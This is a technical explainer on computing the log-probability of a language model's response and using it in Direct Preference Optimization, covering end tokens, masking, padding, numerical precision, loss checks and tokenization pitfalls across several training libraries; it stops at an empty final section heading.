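# The log-probability of a response and its use in Direct Preference Optimization

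## Tokens, preference pairs and the probability of a response

The log-probability of a response measures how likely a language model is to produce that response to a given prompt. The model generates a response piece by piece and gives each piece a probability. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole response, and adding their logarithms gives its log-probability. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a training method of the same name, known as DPO, that compares the log-probabilities of a better and a worse response to the same prompt and adjusts the model in favour of the better one. Length and formatting also affect a response's log-probability, so they can skew the comparison for reasons that have little to do with quality.

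### Models, prompts and preference pairs

A token is a unit of text, often a word or part of one, that a model reads and predicts. Each model has a fixed list of tokens, called its vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin explain in *N-gram Language Models* (2026), a chapter of their textbook on language processing, that a word missing from the list can be split into smaller pieces that are on it, down to single letters if necessary. This report measures length in tokens, so a ten-word sentence may well have a length of more than ten.

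A language model takes a sequence of tokens as input and returns a probability for every token in the vocabulary, with the probabilities adding up to 1. To generate text, a program picks one token from this distribution, appends it to the input and runs the model again. Such models are called autoregressive because the probability of each token depends on all the tokens before it. The starting text is the prompt, written x, and the text that follows is the response, written y. The number of response tokens that enter the score is written |y|. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) gives an example in which the prompt contains the sentence "John seems happy today", a question about whether the sentence is grammatical, and the word "Answer:". The response can be "Yes". The model processes the prompt and response as one sequence, and the user of the model decides where to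 divide them.

In preference training, the model being trained is called the policy, a reinforcement learning term for a rule that assigns probabilities to possible actions. Here the actions are responses, and π(y | x) is the probability that the policy produces response y to prompt x.

A policy usually goes through two stages before preference training. It first learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on prompts paired with good answers, which raises the log-probability it gives to those answers. This stage already uses the same quantity as DPO, but for one answer at a time, without comparing it to another.

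Rafailov and colleagues point out that people's judgements of which answer is better are often easier to collect than good written answers. A preference pair records one such judgement as a prompt x, a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l (w for "win", l for "lose"). In the procedure that Rafailov and colleagues describe, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each prompt and human labelers pick the one they prefer. A model can also pick the responses. For some of the experiments in *SimPO* (2024), which proposes a variant of DPO, Meng, Xia and Chen drew five responses to each prompt, scored them with a separate ranking model, and kept the highest-scoring one as chosen and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. In both procedures, the two responses can differ in length. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) is a book-length introduction to the wider family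 of methods that learn from such data.

DPO also needs a frozen reference model to measure how far the policy has moved. This is usually the policy after supervised fine-tuning, before DPO begins. If the model that wrote the responses is not available, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune a model on only the chosen responses and use it as the reference.

### The chain rule

The probability that two events both happen is the probability of one, multiplied by the probability of the other given that the first has happened. Applying this rule again and again to a response with tokens y₁, y₂, …, yₙ, where n = |y|, gives

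π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

This is an identity that holds for any probability distribution over sequences. Each factor is conditioned on all the earlier tokens, so the identity does not assume that tokens are independent. Older models simplified these factors. The bigram model, which Jurafsky and Martin use to introduce the subject, replaces each factor with the probability of a word given only the word before it. A modern language model computes the full conditional probabilities directly, without this simplification.

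The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so

log π(y | x) = log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

This sum is the response log-probability. Xiao and Zhu write it the same way, with one term for each response token and none for prompt tokens.

The prompt stands to the right of the bar in every term and never to the left. To see what leaving it out of the count amounts to, apply the chain rule to the whole text, prompt included:

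log π(x, y) = log π(x) + log π(y | x).

The term log π(x) measures how likely the model would have been to write the prompt. The user supplied the prompt, so this term is not a measure of the answer. It would also cancel when the sums for two responses in a preference pair are subtracted, because both responses follow the same prompt.

The prompt still has a large effect on the result, because the probability of each response token is conditioned on the prompt. The token "Yes" has a high log-probability after the question about John's sentence and a very low one after a request for an ice cream recipe.

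### Where the response ends

At every step, the model assigns a probability to a special end token, as it does to every other token, and generation stops when the program draws it. The sum is the log-probability of the complete response if it includes the end token's term, and otherwise the log-probability that a response begins with the given tokens.

Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) define two easily confused probabilities in *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials*. The prefix probability of a text is the total probability of everything that begins with that text. The probability of the complete text is smaller, because it equals the prefix probability multiplied by the probability that the end token comes next. *The Harmonic Structure of Information Contours* (2025) describes this last factor as the chance that the model, having generated the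 string, does not continue it.

An example from Jurafsky and Martin shows the difference the end token makes. They estimate a bigram model from about 9,000 questions that people asked a system for finding restaurants in Berkeley. For "i want english food", the model gives the four words probabilities of 0.25, 0.33, 0.0011 and 0.5. Their product, about 0.000045, is the total probability of all queries that begin with those words, including any that continue with "for lunch". The probability that the query ends after "food" is 0.68, so the probability of this exact query is about 0.000031. The sum of the log-probabilities is −10.00 without the end token and −10.39 with it.

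The gap is modest here because "food" is a natural place to stop, but it can be much larger elsewhere. Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of France and a response reads "The capital of France is". Many good answers begin that way, so the prefix probability may be high, although hardly any answer ends there. Leaving out the end token gives the fragment the combined probability of every answer that begins with it, while including the token gives the much lower probability that the answer stops there.

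A more formal reason to include the end token is that it puts finished responses of every length into a single probability distribution, which matters for pairs of unequal length. Without an end token, as Jurafsky and Martin note, the probabilities of all three-word sentences add up to 1, as do those of all four-word sentences, and so on for every length. The model then defines a separate distribution for each length, so the probabilities of a short and a long sentence are not shares of one total.

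The probabilities of all finished responses to a prompt add up to 1 only if generation is certain to stop. Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models*, construct models for which it is not. One has just two symbols, a and b. At each step it writes another a with probability 0.7, ends the text with probability 0.1, and otherwise writes b, after which it writes b forever. Its finite texts have a combined probability of 1/3, and the remaining probability belongs to infinite texts. Generation may also never stop even if the end token always has a positive probability. In another example, that probability shrinks so quickly as the text grows that finite texts account for only about 0.702 of the total. Du and colleagues call a model "tight" if its finite texts have a combined probability of 1, and they prove that language models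 built on the Transformer, the architecture of most large language models, are always tight. For these models, the log-probability of a finished response is the logarithm of its share of the total probability of all finished responses to the prompt.

### The sign and size of the sum

A probability is never greater than 1, so its logarithm is never greater than 0. A token with probability 0.9 contributes −0.105 to the sum, one with probability 0.5 contributes −0.693, and one with probability 0.01 contributes −4.605. A token contributes 0 only if its probability is 1. Each additional token therefore lowers the sum or leaves it unchanged.

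This rule applies when tokens are added to a given text. A longer finished answer can still have a higher sum than a shorter one, because the probability of the end token depends on where the answer stops. For example, after the fragment "The capital of France is", the model might end the response with probability 0.001, but write "Paris" with probability 0.9 and then end with probability 0.8. After "is", the broken-off answer adds log 0.001, or −6.91, to the sum, while the complete answer adds log 0.9 + log 0.8, or −0.33. The complete answer is therefore 720 times as probable, although it is one word longer. Meng and colleagues write that longer sequences tend to have lower log-probabilities. The tendency is strong because most tokens lower the sum and a long answer has many of them.

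The summed log-probability of an answer of ordinary length is a large negative number. If 300 tokens have an average log-probability of −0.7, the sum is −210, which corresponds to a probability of about 10⁻⁹¹. The total is this small even though the model gave a typical token a probability of about one half, which is quite high for a choice among many thousands of tokens. The whole response is improbable because there are so many other ways to write 300 tokens, and most of the sensible ones differ from this one by a few words.

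Such probabilities can be too small for a computer to store. The smallest positive number in the common 32-bit format is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, and at one half per token, a product of probabilities falls below it after roughly 150 tokens. The computer then stores zero, which has no logarithm. A 64-bit format has the same problem after a little over a thousand tokens. Both formats can easily store a logarithm such as −210. Jurafsky and Martin report that language model software always stores and computes these probabilities as logarithms for this reason, converting them back only at the end, if needed.

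Logarithms also make it easy to compare two responses, because the difference between two log-probabilities is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities. Small differences per token add up over a long response. If one response of 300 tokens averages −0.70 per token and another averages −0.71, their log-probabilities are −210 and −213, and the model is about 20 times as likely to produce the first. The DPO loss subtracts the reference model's log-probability from the policy's for each response, then takes the difference between the two results.

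### The per-token average and a running example

Dividing the response log-probability by |y| gives the per-token average. It is closely related to perplexity, the standard measure of how well a language model predicts a text. Jurafsky and Martin define perplexity as the inverse of the text's probability, normalized for length by taking the Nth root, where N is the number of tokens:

perplexity = π(y | x)^(−1/|y|) = e^(−per-token average).

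Here the definition applies to a response, so |y| replaces N. A higher average log-probability means a lower perplexity, so ranking responses by one gives the reverse of ranking them by the other.

Perplexity can be interpreted as an effective number of options. In an example from the same chapter, a toy language has three words, "red", "blue" and "green". If each word always has probability 1/3, every text has a perplexity of 3. If "red" has probability 0.8 and the other two have 0.1 each, the text "red red red red blue" has a perplexity of 1.89, because most of it is easy to predict. The 300-token response above has a perplexity of e^0.7, or about 2, as if there were two equally likely tokens at each step.

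This figure depends strongly on how much of the preceding text a model takes into account. Jurafsky and Martin trained three simple models on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested them on another 1.5 million. The model that ignored context had a perplexity of 962, the one that used the previous word had a perplexity of 170, and the one that used the previous two words had a perplexity of 109. These correspond to average log-probabilities per word of −6.87, −5.14 and −4.69. The test text was the same each time, so the whole improvement came from conditioning on more of the preceding words.

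The token count used in the average must cover the same tokens as the sum, so if the sum includes the end token's log-probability, |y| must count the end token too. Perplexities are comparable only between models with identical vocabularies, because a different vocabulary would split the same text into a different number of tokens. A policy and a reference model that started as the same model have the same vocabulary.

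The sum and the average of the token log-probabilities can rank two responses in opposite order. In the following example, which uses invented probabilities, the chosen response has three tokens and the rejected response has five, counting the end token in each. The sums use unrounded logarithms.

| | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.6, 0.9, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 |
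| Their logarithms | −0.693, −0.223, −0.105 | −0.511, −0.105, −0.357, −0.223, −0.105 |
| Probability of the response | 0.360 | 0.272 |
| Sum | −1.022 | −1.301 |
| Per-token average | −0.341 | −0.260 |
| Perplexity | 1.41 | 1.30 |

The chosen answer has the higher summed log-probability, and the policy is about 1.3 times as likely to produce it as the rejected one. The average log-probability per token is higher for the rejected answer, because its tokens are easier to predict, with a geometric mean probability of 0.77 against 0.71 for the chosen answer. The rejected answer has the lower sum only because it has five tokens, while the chosen answer has three.

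Both figures are valid. The sum measures how probable the whole response is, and the average measures how predictable its tokens are. The original form of DPO uses the probabilities of whole responses, so it sums log-probabilities, while Meng and colleagues argue for averaging them.

The chosen answer has three tokens and a sum of −1.022, so a five-token answer has the same average if its sum is 5/3 × −1.022, or about −1.703. Any five-token answer with a sum between −1.703 and −1.022 therefore has a lower sum than the chosen answer but a higher average. This range widens as the difference in length grows. If the chosen answer has 100 tokens and a sum of −70, a rejected answer of 300 tokens could have a sum anywhere between −210 and −70 and still have the higher average.

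## Computing the sum from a model's outputs

For every position in a text, a language model returns a list of raw scores called logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. A few lines of code turn these lists into the log-probability of a response.

### From logits to the sum

The program joins the prompt and the response into one sequence and runs the model on it once. The output at position t contains the logits for the token at position t + 1, so the program uses the output at the last prompt token to score the first response token. It discards the output at the last response token, which predicts what would follow the finished response. The first token of the sequence has no output before it, but it belongs to the prompt and needs no score.

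The log-softmax function converts logits into log-probabilities. If z(v) is the logit of token v, then

log p(v) = z(v) − log Σ exp(z(u)),

where the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary. In a vocabulary of three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, the second term is 2.408 and the log-probabilities are −0.408, −1.408 and −2.408. Adding the same constant to all logits leaves the result unchanged. Software exploits this by subtracting the largest logit first, because a logit of 100 would otherwise cause an overflow: e¹⁰⁰ is too large for a 32-bit number.

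From each list, the program keeps only the entry for the token that actually comes next in the text. It multiplies these entries by the response mask, which has a one for each position that enters the sum and a zero for every other, and adds up the products. With positions counted from 1, the whole computation is:

```
tokens = prompt + response               # T tokens
logits = model(tokens)                   # T lists, one logit per vocabulary entry
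logp   = log_softmax(logits[1 to T-1])   # drop the last list
scores = entry in logp for each of tokens[2 to T]
total  = sum(scores * mask[2 to T])
```

The code in Hugging Face's *Training customization*, a documentation page for the company's training library TRL, follows the same steps.

The next table traces the running example through them. In this example, the prompt has four tokens, and two filler tokens extend the shorter row so that both rows have nine. All the scores are invented, including those for prompt and filler tokens.

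| Token scored | Output used | Chosen row: score | Mask | Rejected row: score | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (prompt) | 1 | −3.912 | 0 | −3.912 | 0 |
| 3 (prompt) | 2 | −1.204 | 0 | −1.204 | 0 |
| 4 (prompt) | 3 | −0.511 | 0 | −0.511 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | −0.693 | 1 | −0.511 | 1 |
| 6 | 5 | −0.223 | 1 | −0.105 | 1 |
| 7 | 6 | −0.105 (end token) | 1 | −0.357 | 1 |
| 8 | 7 | −6.908 (filler) | 0 | −0.223 | 1 |
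| 9 | 8 | −6.908 (filler) | 0 | −0.105 (end token) | 1 |
| Masked sum | | −1.022 | | −1.301 | |

One run of the model is enough to score a response because the program already has the whole text. In a Transformer language model, causal masking restricts each position to information from itself and earlier positions. The output at position 6 is therefore the same whether or not tokens 7 to 9 are present, and it is conditioned on exactly the tokens that the chain rule requires. During generation, the model cannot process a token until that token has been produced, so a 300-token response takes about 300 successive steps to generate.

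### Batches and padding

Graphics processors work best on rectangular arrays, so training programs stack several sequences as the rows of a batch and pad the shorter rows with filler. A preference pair takes two rows, each with its own copy of the prompt. TRL pads every row to the length of the longest one in the batch, according to Hugging Face's *Reducing Memory Usage*. Google's library for its Gemma models pads to a fixed maximum length instead, as Gemma's *gm.data.ContrastiveTask* documents.

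The response mask keeps the scores of padding tokens out of the sum, and a separate attention mask prevents real tokens from attending to padding. The attention mask is essential when padding comes before the text, since the model would otherwise condition every real token on it. When padding comes after the text, causal masking already prevents this.

The order of the rows matters too. TRL puts the chosen responses in the first half of the batch and the rejected ones in the second half, while NVIDIA's library NeMo RL alternates them (*Source code for nemo_rl.algorithms.loss_functions*, 2025). A program that splits one library's batch by the other's rule will compare responses to different prompts.

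Padding can waste a lot of computation. If a batch contains one row of 1,000 tokens and seven of 100, almost four fifths of its positions are padding. TRL can instead lay all the sequences end to end in a single row. Hugging Face recommends this only with FlashAttention 2 or 3, fast attention routines that can keep the sequences separate. Without that separation, the score of one response could depend on the text of another.

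By default, TRL cuts the joined prompt and response to 1,024 tokens, according to Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*. If this removes the end of the response, the sum is the log-probability of a prefix and has no term for the end token. Gemma's data class raises an error when a text is too long, unless the user turns on truncation.

### Storing the reference sums

DPO needs four sums per pair, two from the policy and two from the reference model. The policy's sums change with every update. The reference model is frozen and the responses are fixed, so its sums stay the same, and a program can compute them once before training and reuse them.

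Storing the reference model's sums for 60,000 pairs takes 120,000 numbers, or about half a megabyte in 32-bit format. Keeping a reference model with 7 billion parameters in memory takes 14 GB at two bytes per parameter. Storing the sums also saves some computation. By a common rule of thumb, computing the gradients takes twice as many operations as running the model forward, so the reference model accounts for about a quarter of the computation in each pass through the data. TRL makes three passes by default, so running the reference model only in the first saves about a sixth of the total.

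TRL offers this as an option that is off by default. Hugging Face lists several settings that are incompatible with it, including one that periodically blends the policy into the reference model, because the blending makes the old sums obsolete. The option also doesn't work with streamed datasets.

Stored sums are valid only for the exact tokens and mask that produced them, so they must be recomputed if the formatting or maximum length changes. NeMo RL's loss function takes one reference value per token instead of one per response. Storing these values takes more space, but the program can apply a different mask or take an average without running the reference model again.

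### Memory

A single pair with 2,000 tokens in each row has 4,000 positions. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, its logits are 512 million numbers, which take up about 2 GB in 32-bit format. The scores that the program keeps at the end, one per position, take up 16 KB. Training needs still more memory, because the gradient with respect to the logits is as large as the logits. AgileRL's *Memory-efficient log-probabilities*, from the documentation of a reinforcement learning library, gives the example of eight sequences of 2,048 tokens with a vocabulary of 152,000, whose logits take up about 5 GB even at two bytes each.

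*From Projection to Prediction* (2025) points out that the loss ultimately uses only one logit per position. The normalizing term in log-softmax depends on all the others, but it is a single number that a program can accumulate piece by piece, without storing all the logits at once. The method in *Cut Your Losses in Large-Vocabulary Language Models* (Wijmans, Huval and colleagues, 2024) computes the correct token's logit and adds up the normalizing term in the processor's small, fast memory. For Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, this cut the memory for computing the loss from 24 GB to 1 MB without slowing training. That experiment used the ordinary next-token loss, but DPO needs the same per-token quantity.

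A simpler approach is to process a few hundred positions at a time and discard their logits before moving on. NVIDIA's *Direct Preference Optimization in NeMo RL* describes an option that does this in chunks of 256 tokens for both the policy and the reference model. The losses are numerically equivalent. With a vocabulary of 128,000, the logits for one chunk take about 130 MB. AgileRL always works in chunks and recomputes each one to compute the gradients, which saves memory but requires some extra computation.

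TRL uses a similar method by default for supervised fine-tuning, where it typically cuts peak memory by about 30%. The method also skips computing the logits for positions that do not count towards the loss. For DPO, TRL relies on Liger Kernel, a separate package of optimized routines. Liger Kernel does not work with stored reference sums, so users have to choose between the two ways of saving memory.

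### Numerical precision

Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that covers nearly the same range as 32-bit numbers but has 8 significant binary digits instead of 24. The gap between neighbouring values grows with their size. Between 256 and 512, bfloat16 values are 2 apart, while 32-bit values are about 0.00003 apart.

A response's log-probability can easily be near −300, and DPO depends on small differences between such numbers. Suppose the policy gives a response −300.9 and the reference model gives it −301.1, so the log-ratio is 0.2. In bfloat16 the two sums round to −300 and −302, and the log-ratio becomes 2. If the sums are −300.1 and −300.9, both round to −300, and the log-ratio becomes 0 instead of 0.8. Early in training, when the policy is still close to the reference model, the rounding error can be larger than the log-ratio itself.

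Adding up the terms in bfloat16 can also cause the running total to get stuck. Once the total reaches −256, adding −0.7 gives −256.7, which rounds back to −256, so the total stays there however many such tokens follow. Some software avoids this by adding in 32-bit precision and rounding only the result, but a result below −256 is still rounded to an even number.

The remedy is to convert the logits to 32-bit before log-softmax and keep the resulting values in that format through the final subtraction. NVIDIA converts the logits to 32-bit in its DPO loss. OLMo-core, the training library for the open OLMo models, does the same in the function in *Source code for olmo_core.generate.utils*. AgileRL also computes log-probabilities in 32-bit by default, but then converts them back to the model's own format, so a program that sums them has to convert them to 32-bit again.

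Converting logits to a higher-precision format cannot restore digits already lost to rounding. Between 16 and 32, bfloat16 values are 0.125 apart, so rounding can shift a logit in that range by up to about 0.06. If the errors are independent, they can change the summed log-probability by roughly 0.5 over 300 uncertain tokens. When the policy and the reference model are identical and run in the same way, their errors are identical and cancel in the difference between their log-probabilities, but they cancel less well as the models diverge.

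### Checking the starting loss

The DPO loss for one pair is −log σ(margin), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ) and the margin is β times the chosen response's log-ratio minus β times the rejected one's. Training normally starts with the policy equal to the reference model, so both log-ratios are 0 and the initial loss is −log σ(0) = log 2 ≈ 0.693 for every pair and every β.

A different starting value suggests that the two models' sums don't match. The program may have loaded the wrong reference model, or it may be using reference sums stored under an older chat template. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, also makes the sums differ, and TRL disables it by default. Such problems may barely change the average loss. If random differences scatter the margins around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.3, the average rises by only about 0.01. TRL also reports the average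 over ten training steps by default, so its first figure may already reflect some learning. Checking individual pairs before the first update is a stricter test.

A pair can have a loss of exactly 0.693 even when both log-ratios are wrong, because the loss depends only on the difference between them. A convention in NVIDIA's file could cause such an error. Its DPO loss drops the last stored reference value in each row, while its policy-gradient loss, used for reinforcement learning, drops the first, so the two need lists with different alignments. If a program gave the DPO loss a list meant for the other one, it would subtract the previous token's reference score from each token's score. Almost everything would cancel, leaving the score of the final response token minus that of the last prompt token. In the running example, this is −0.105 + 0.511, or about 0.405, for both responses, so the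 margin would still be 0 and the loss 0.693. Checking that the implicit reward of each response starts at 0 would catch this error. Both TRL and NeMo RL log these rewards separately.

Neither test detects an error that affects both models in the same way. In the following table, the policy and the reference model are identical, and the same error affects both.

| Computation | Chosen score | Rejected score | Starting loss |
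|---|---|---|---|
| Correct sum | −1.022 | −1.301 | 0.693 |
| Average in place of the sum | −0.341 | −0.260 | 0.693 |
| Mask one position too late | −7.236 | −0.791 | 0.693 |
| No mask | −20.464 | −6.928 | 0.693 |

The late mask misses the first token of each response and counts a filler token in the chosen row. If the program doesn't shift the outputs, it measures how likely each token is to follow itself. It does so for both models, so the starting loss stays at 0.693, as it does with the late mask. Splitting the batch into the wrong pairs doesn't change the starting loss either.

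A programmer can catch most of these errors by testing the code with artificial logits. If all logits are 0, every token in a vocabulary of 128,000 has a log-probability of −11.76, so the log-probability must be −35.28 for the three-token response and −58.80 for the five-token response. Code that averages would return −11.76 for both, and a mask with the wrong number of ones would give the wrong multiple of −11.76. To test the alignment, the programmer can set the correct token's logit to a very large value at each output that scores a response token. Correct code then returns a sum close to 0, while a wrong shift or a misplaced mask produces a large negative number.

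Another test uses a response that the model has just written. The generation software can record each token's log-probability as it generates the response, and the scoring code should reproduce these values. During policy-gradient training, NeMo RL monitors how well they agree by averaging e raised to the absolute difference between the two log-probabilities, which gives 1 if they match exactly.

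### How three libraries compute it

The code that Rafailov and colleagues published with DPO takes the log-probability of each response as input, so the caller has to apply the mask and the shift and sum the token log-probabilities beforehand. Current libraries include these steps, though some details differ.

| Library | Name of the mask | Where the shift happens | How token scores combine |
|---|---|---|---|
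| TRL | `completion_mask` | in the loss code | sum, with an average as an option |
| NeMo RL (2025 code) | `token_mask` | in the loss code | sum, or average if a setting is on |
| Gemma | `sequence_mask` | before the loss | not stated in the documentation |

TRL multiplies the token scores by the mask and sums them for each model, then subtracts the reference sum from the policy sum. NeMo RL subtracts token by token first, then applies the mask and sums, which gives the same result apart from rounding. If the user sets `preference_average_log_probs` to true, NeMo RL divides the sum by the number of tokens in the mask. NVIDIA's *nemo_rl.algorithms.loss.loss_functions* documents a newer version in which the rule is the same but the loss function receives log-probabilities instead of logits.

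Google's version is less clear. Gemma's *gm.losses.DpoLoss* takes the tokens to predict, a mask, and the logits of the policy and of the reference model (called the anchor). The tokens and logits have the same length, which implies that the user has already shifted them. The `normalize_by` setting applies to the finished loss values, one per pair, and does not determine whether the class sums or averages the token log-probabilities within a response.

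A small experiment would show whether the loss uses the sum or the average of the token log-ratios. Suppose a chosen response has ten tokens, and artificial logits give each of them a log-ratio of 1 and every token in the rejected response a log-ratio of 0. With the default scale of 0.1 (named tau in Gemma, where it plays the role of β), a sum gives a margin of 1 and a loss of 0.313, while an average gives a margin of 0.1 and a loss of 0.644.

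## Which tokens count as the response

The log-probability code accepts any response mask, so the implementer has to choose which positions to set to one. A sound rule is to score the tokens that the policy must generate itself in use, including the end token, and to treat everything from the user, the chat software or a tool as context.

### Masking the prompt

In the original DPO loss, the margin is the same whether or not the loss mask excludes the prompt. Both rows of a pair begin with the same prompt tokens, and causal masking keeps later tokens from affecting their log-probabilities, so under each model the prompt has the same log-probability in both rows. Let p be the prompt's log-ratio, and r_w and r_l the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses. With the prompt included, the margin is β[(p + r_w) − (p + r_l)] = β(r_w − r_l). The prompt's contributions to the gradient also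 cancel.

They don't cancel in a per-token average. If m prompt tokens enter the count, the difference between the averages becomes

(p + r_w)/(m + |y_w|) − (p + r_l)/(m + |y_l|),

and a nonzero p drops out only when the two responses have the same length. The following table uses the lengths from the running example and three scored prompt tokens. The log-ratios are invented: −1.2 for the prompt, 0.6 for the chosen response and 0.5 for the rejected one.

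| | Chosen (3 tokens) | Rejected (5 tokens) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, prompt masked | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.100 |
| Sum, prompt scored | −0.600 | −0.700 | 0.100 |
| Average, prompt masked | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Average, prompt scored | −0.100 | −0.088 | −0.013 |

With the prompt in the average, the comparison changes sign.

The prompt's log-probability cancels when DPO compares the chosen and rejected responses, but not in a loss on a single response. Supervised fine-tuning with an unmasked prompt therefore trains the model to write users' questions as well as answers. This matters for preference training because many recipes mix losses. One Hugging Face example combines DPO, at a weight of 0.8, with a fine-tuning loss on the chosen response, at a weight of 1.0.

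Libraries differ on whether they mask the prompt by default. PyTorch's torchtune leaves prompts out of the loss for preference data unless the user sets `train_on_input`. LMFlow, a library from OptimalScale, has a `mask_prompt` option for DPO that is off by default. Masking is safer even for a plain sum, because a long prompt makes the sums larger in magnitude, which increases rounding error. A prompt of 2,000 tokens with a log-probability of −2 each adds −4,000 to the sums for both the chosen and rejected responses, and bfloat16 values of that size are 16 apart.

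### Where the prompt ends

Hugging Face illustrates its data format with the prompt "The sky is" and the responses " blue." and " green.", each beginning with a space. *Are you going to finish that?* (Xu, Liu et al., 2026) explains that tokenizers conventionally split text to the left of each space before learning a vocabulary. A token that contains a word can therefore begin with a space but not end with one. Because the space is in the response, the prompt ends where a token ends, and tokenizing the prompt and response separately gives the same tokens as tokenizing them together.

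Moving the space to the end of the prompt changes this. In the table, ␣ marks a space.

| Text and method | Prompt tokens | Response tokens |
|---|---|---|
| "The sky is" + " blue.", either method | The, ␣sky, ␣is | ␣blue, . |
| "The sky is " + "blue.", tokenized separately | The, ␣sky, ␣is, ␣ | blue, . |
| The same, tokenized jointly and cut after four tokens | The, ␣sky, ␣is, ␣blue | . |
| The same, with the cut moved back by one token | The, ␣sky, ␣is | ␣blue, . |

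Tokenizing the prompt and response separately produces a lone space token followed by "blue", a sequence that is rare in ordinary training text. The model has learned that a space usually shares a token with the word after it, so a lone space is evidence that no ordinary word comes next, and the model gives "blue" a low probability.

The joint method in the third row wrongly counts the colour as part of the prompt. The prompt has four tokens when tokenized alone, so the program assigns the first four tokens of the joint sequence to the prompt. Both responses then consist of a full stop and an end token, and the sum omits the only word that differs between them. To prevent this, a program can check that the joint sequence begins with the prompt's own tokens and move the boundary back if it doesn't.

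Xu and colleagues measured how much a bad split can lower the log-probability of a text. They gave Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, the text "natural language processin" followed by "g". The phrase has a log-probability of −16.9 when tokenized as a whole and −34.1 when a token boundary is forced before the "g". After "natural language", the model assigns a probability of 0.788 to "processing" but only 0.0000135 to the pieces of "processin". The final "g" then gets a probability of 0.002, so a mask that begins there would count a log-probability of −6.2 for an obvious letter.

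Ending a prompt after a complete word can cause the same problem in text without spaces between words. Across seven tokenizers, Xu and colleagues found that 14% to 25% of word boundaries in Chinese Wikipedia fell inside a token. The rate in German was 3% to 38%, because of compound words. In code, at least half of the boundaries after punctuation marks fell inside a token for every tokenizer except Gemma's. When Xu and colleagues ended prompts at such points and asked models to finish repeating a given sentence, the correct next token typically had about a thousandth of the probability it had when the prompt ended at a token boundary, which lowers its log-probability by about 7. Larger models often did worse.

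TRL has tokenized the prompt and response both together and separately. Version 0.8.6 tokenizes them together, skips as many tokens as the prompt has, and treats the rest as the response, according to Hugging Face's documentation. Cerebras does the same in its DPO code. In Hugging Face's 2025 tests for TRL, the program tokenizes "The sky is" and " blue" separately and appends an end token. For supervised fine-tuning, TRL joins the two texts before tokenizing them, according to Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*.

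Joint tokenization produces the sequences that the model saw in earlier training, while separate tokenization matches actual use, where a program has to tokenize the prompt before any response exists. The choice makes no difference if the boundary is clean, so it is best to fix the data. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) describes how lm-eval, a program for testing language models, moves any space at the end of a prompt to the start of the answer.

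TRL also accepts pairs without a separate prompt, such as "The sky is blue." and "The sky is green.", though Hugging Face recommends stating the prompt. For this pair, a program that takes the longest shared prefix as the prompt gets "The sky is ", with a trailing space. If the colours are "green" and "grey", the prompt becomes "The sky is gre" and the responses become "en." and "y."

### The header and the end token

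In a chat model, the boundary usually falls within the chat template. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) tokenizes a conversation in which the user asks for 2+2 and Qwen2.5 answers "4." The tokens after the user's turn are as follows.

| Token | Supplied by | Mask |
|---|---|---|
| Marker that opens a turn | template | 0 |
| "assistant" | template | 0 |
| Newline | template | 0 |
| "4" | model | 1 |
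| "." | model | 1 |
| End token | model | 1 |
| Newline | template | 0 |

The first three tokens form the assistant header, which the chat software adds to the prompt before the model starts to write. Scoring them by mistake changes both sums by the same amount, so the summed margin stays the same, but the averages change. If the header tokens have probability 1, they leave both sums unchanged and add three tokens to each length. In the running example, the averages of −0.341 and −0.260 become −0.170 and −0.163, which removes nine tenths of the difference.

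Leaving the header out of the sequence is worse. The first word of the answer then appears where the model predicts a header, so it gets a very low log-probability. The size of the drop can depend on the word, so the drops for the two responses may not cancel.

The end token counts because the model has to write it to stop. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) also counts it in the response's length whenever it is scored. If the mask excludes the end token, each sum rises by the negative of that token's log-probability. In the running example, both end tokens have a probability of 0.9, so both sums rise by 0.105 and their difference stays the same. The broken-off answer "The capital of France is" would gain 6.9, because its end token has a probability of only about 0.001. Excluding the end token also means the policy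 gets no direct training on when to stop. Llama 3's developers nevertheless left both header and end tokens out of the DPO loss, because scoring them could make the model repeat itself at the end of an answer or stop abruptly.

A program can also exclude the end token by accident. TRL uses the end token as padding when a tokenizer has no padding token. Code that builds the mask by excluding every padding token would then exclude the real end token too. Building the mask from the recorded length of each response avoids this.

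A base model, trained only to continue text, may end documents with one token while its chat template ends turns with another. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, Hugging Face tells users to set the end token to the one the template uses. Otherwise the program may score a token that the chat software doesn't treat as the end of a turn. With either token, the newline that the template adds afterward needs a mask value of zero, because generation has already stopped by then.

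Finding the header in a tokenized conversation can be difficult when the template marks turns with ordinary text, which, unlike special tokens, can merge with its neighbours. hamel.dev's *Tokenization Gotchas* compares two programs that format the same conversation. One joins strings and then tokenizes them, while the other, Axolotl, joins lists of tokens. The opening bracket of the instruction marker gets token ID 29961 in the first and 518 in the second. A forum post, *Tokenizer causes TRL completion data collator failure*, describes a related fault, in which a search for the header's tokens can fail because the header splits differently on its own than in the conversation.

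EasyDeL, another training library, avoids the search by applying the template to the conversation with and without the answer and taking the additional text as the response. It raises an error if the longer text doesn't begin with the shorter one.

### Earlier turns and tool outputs

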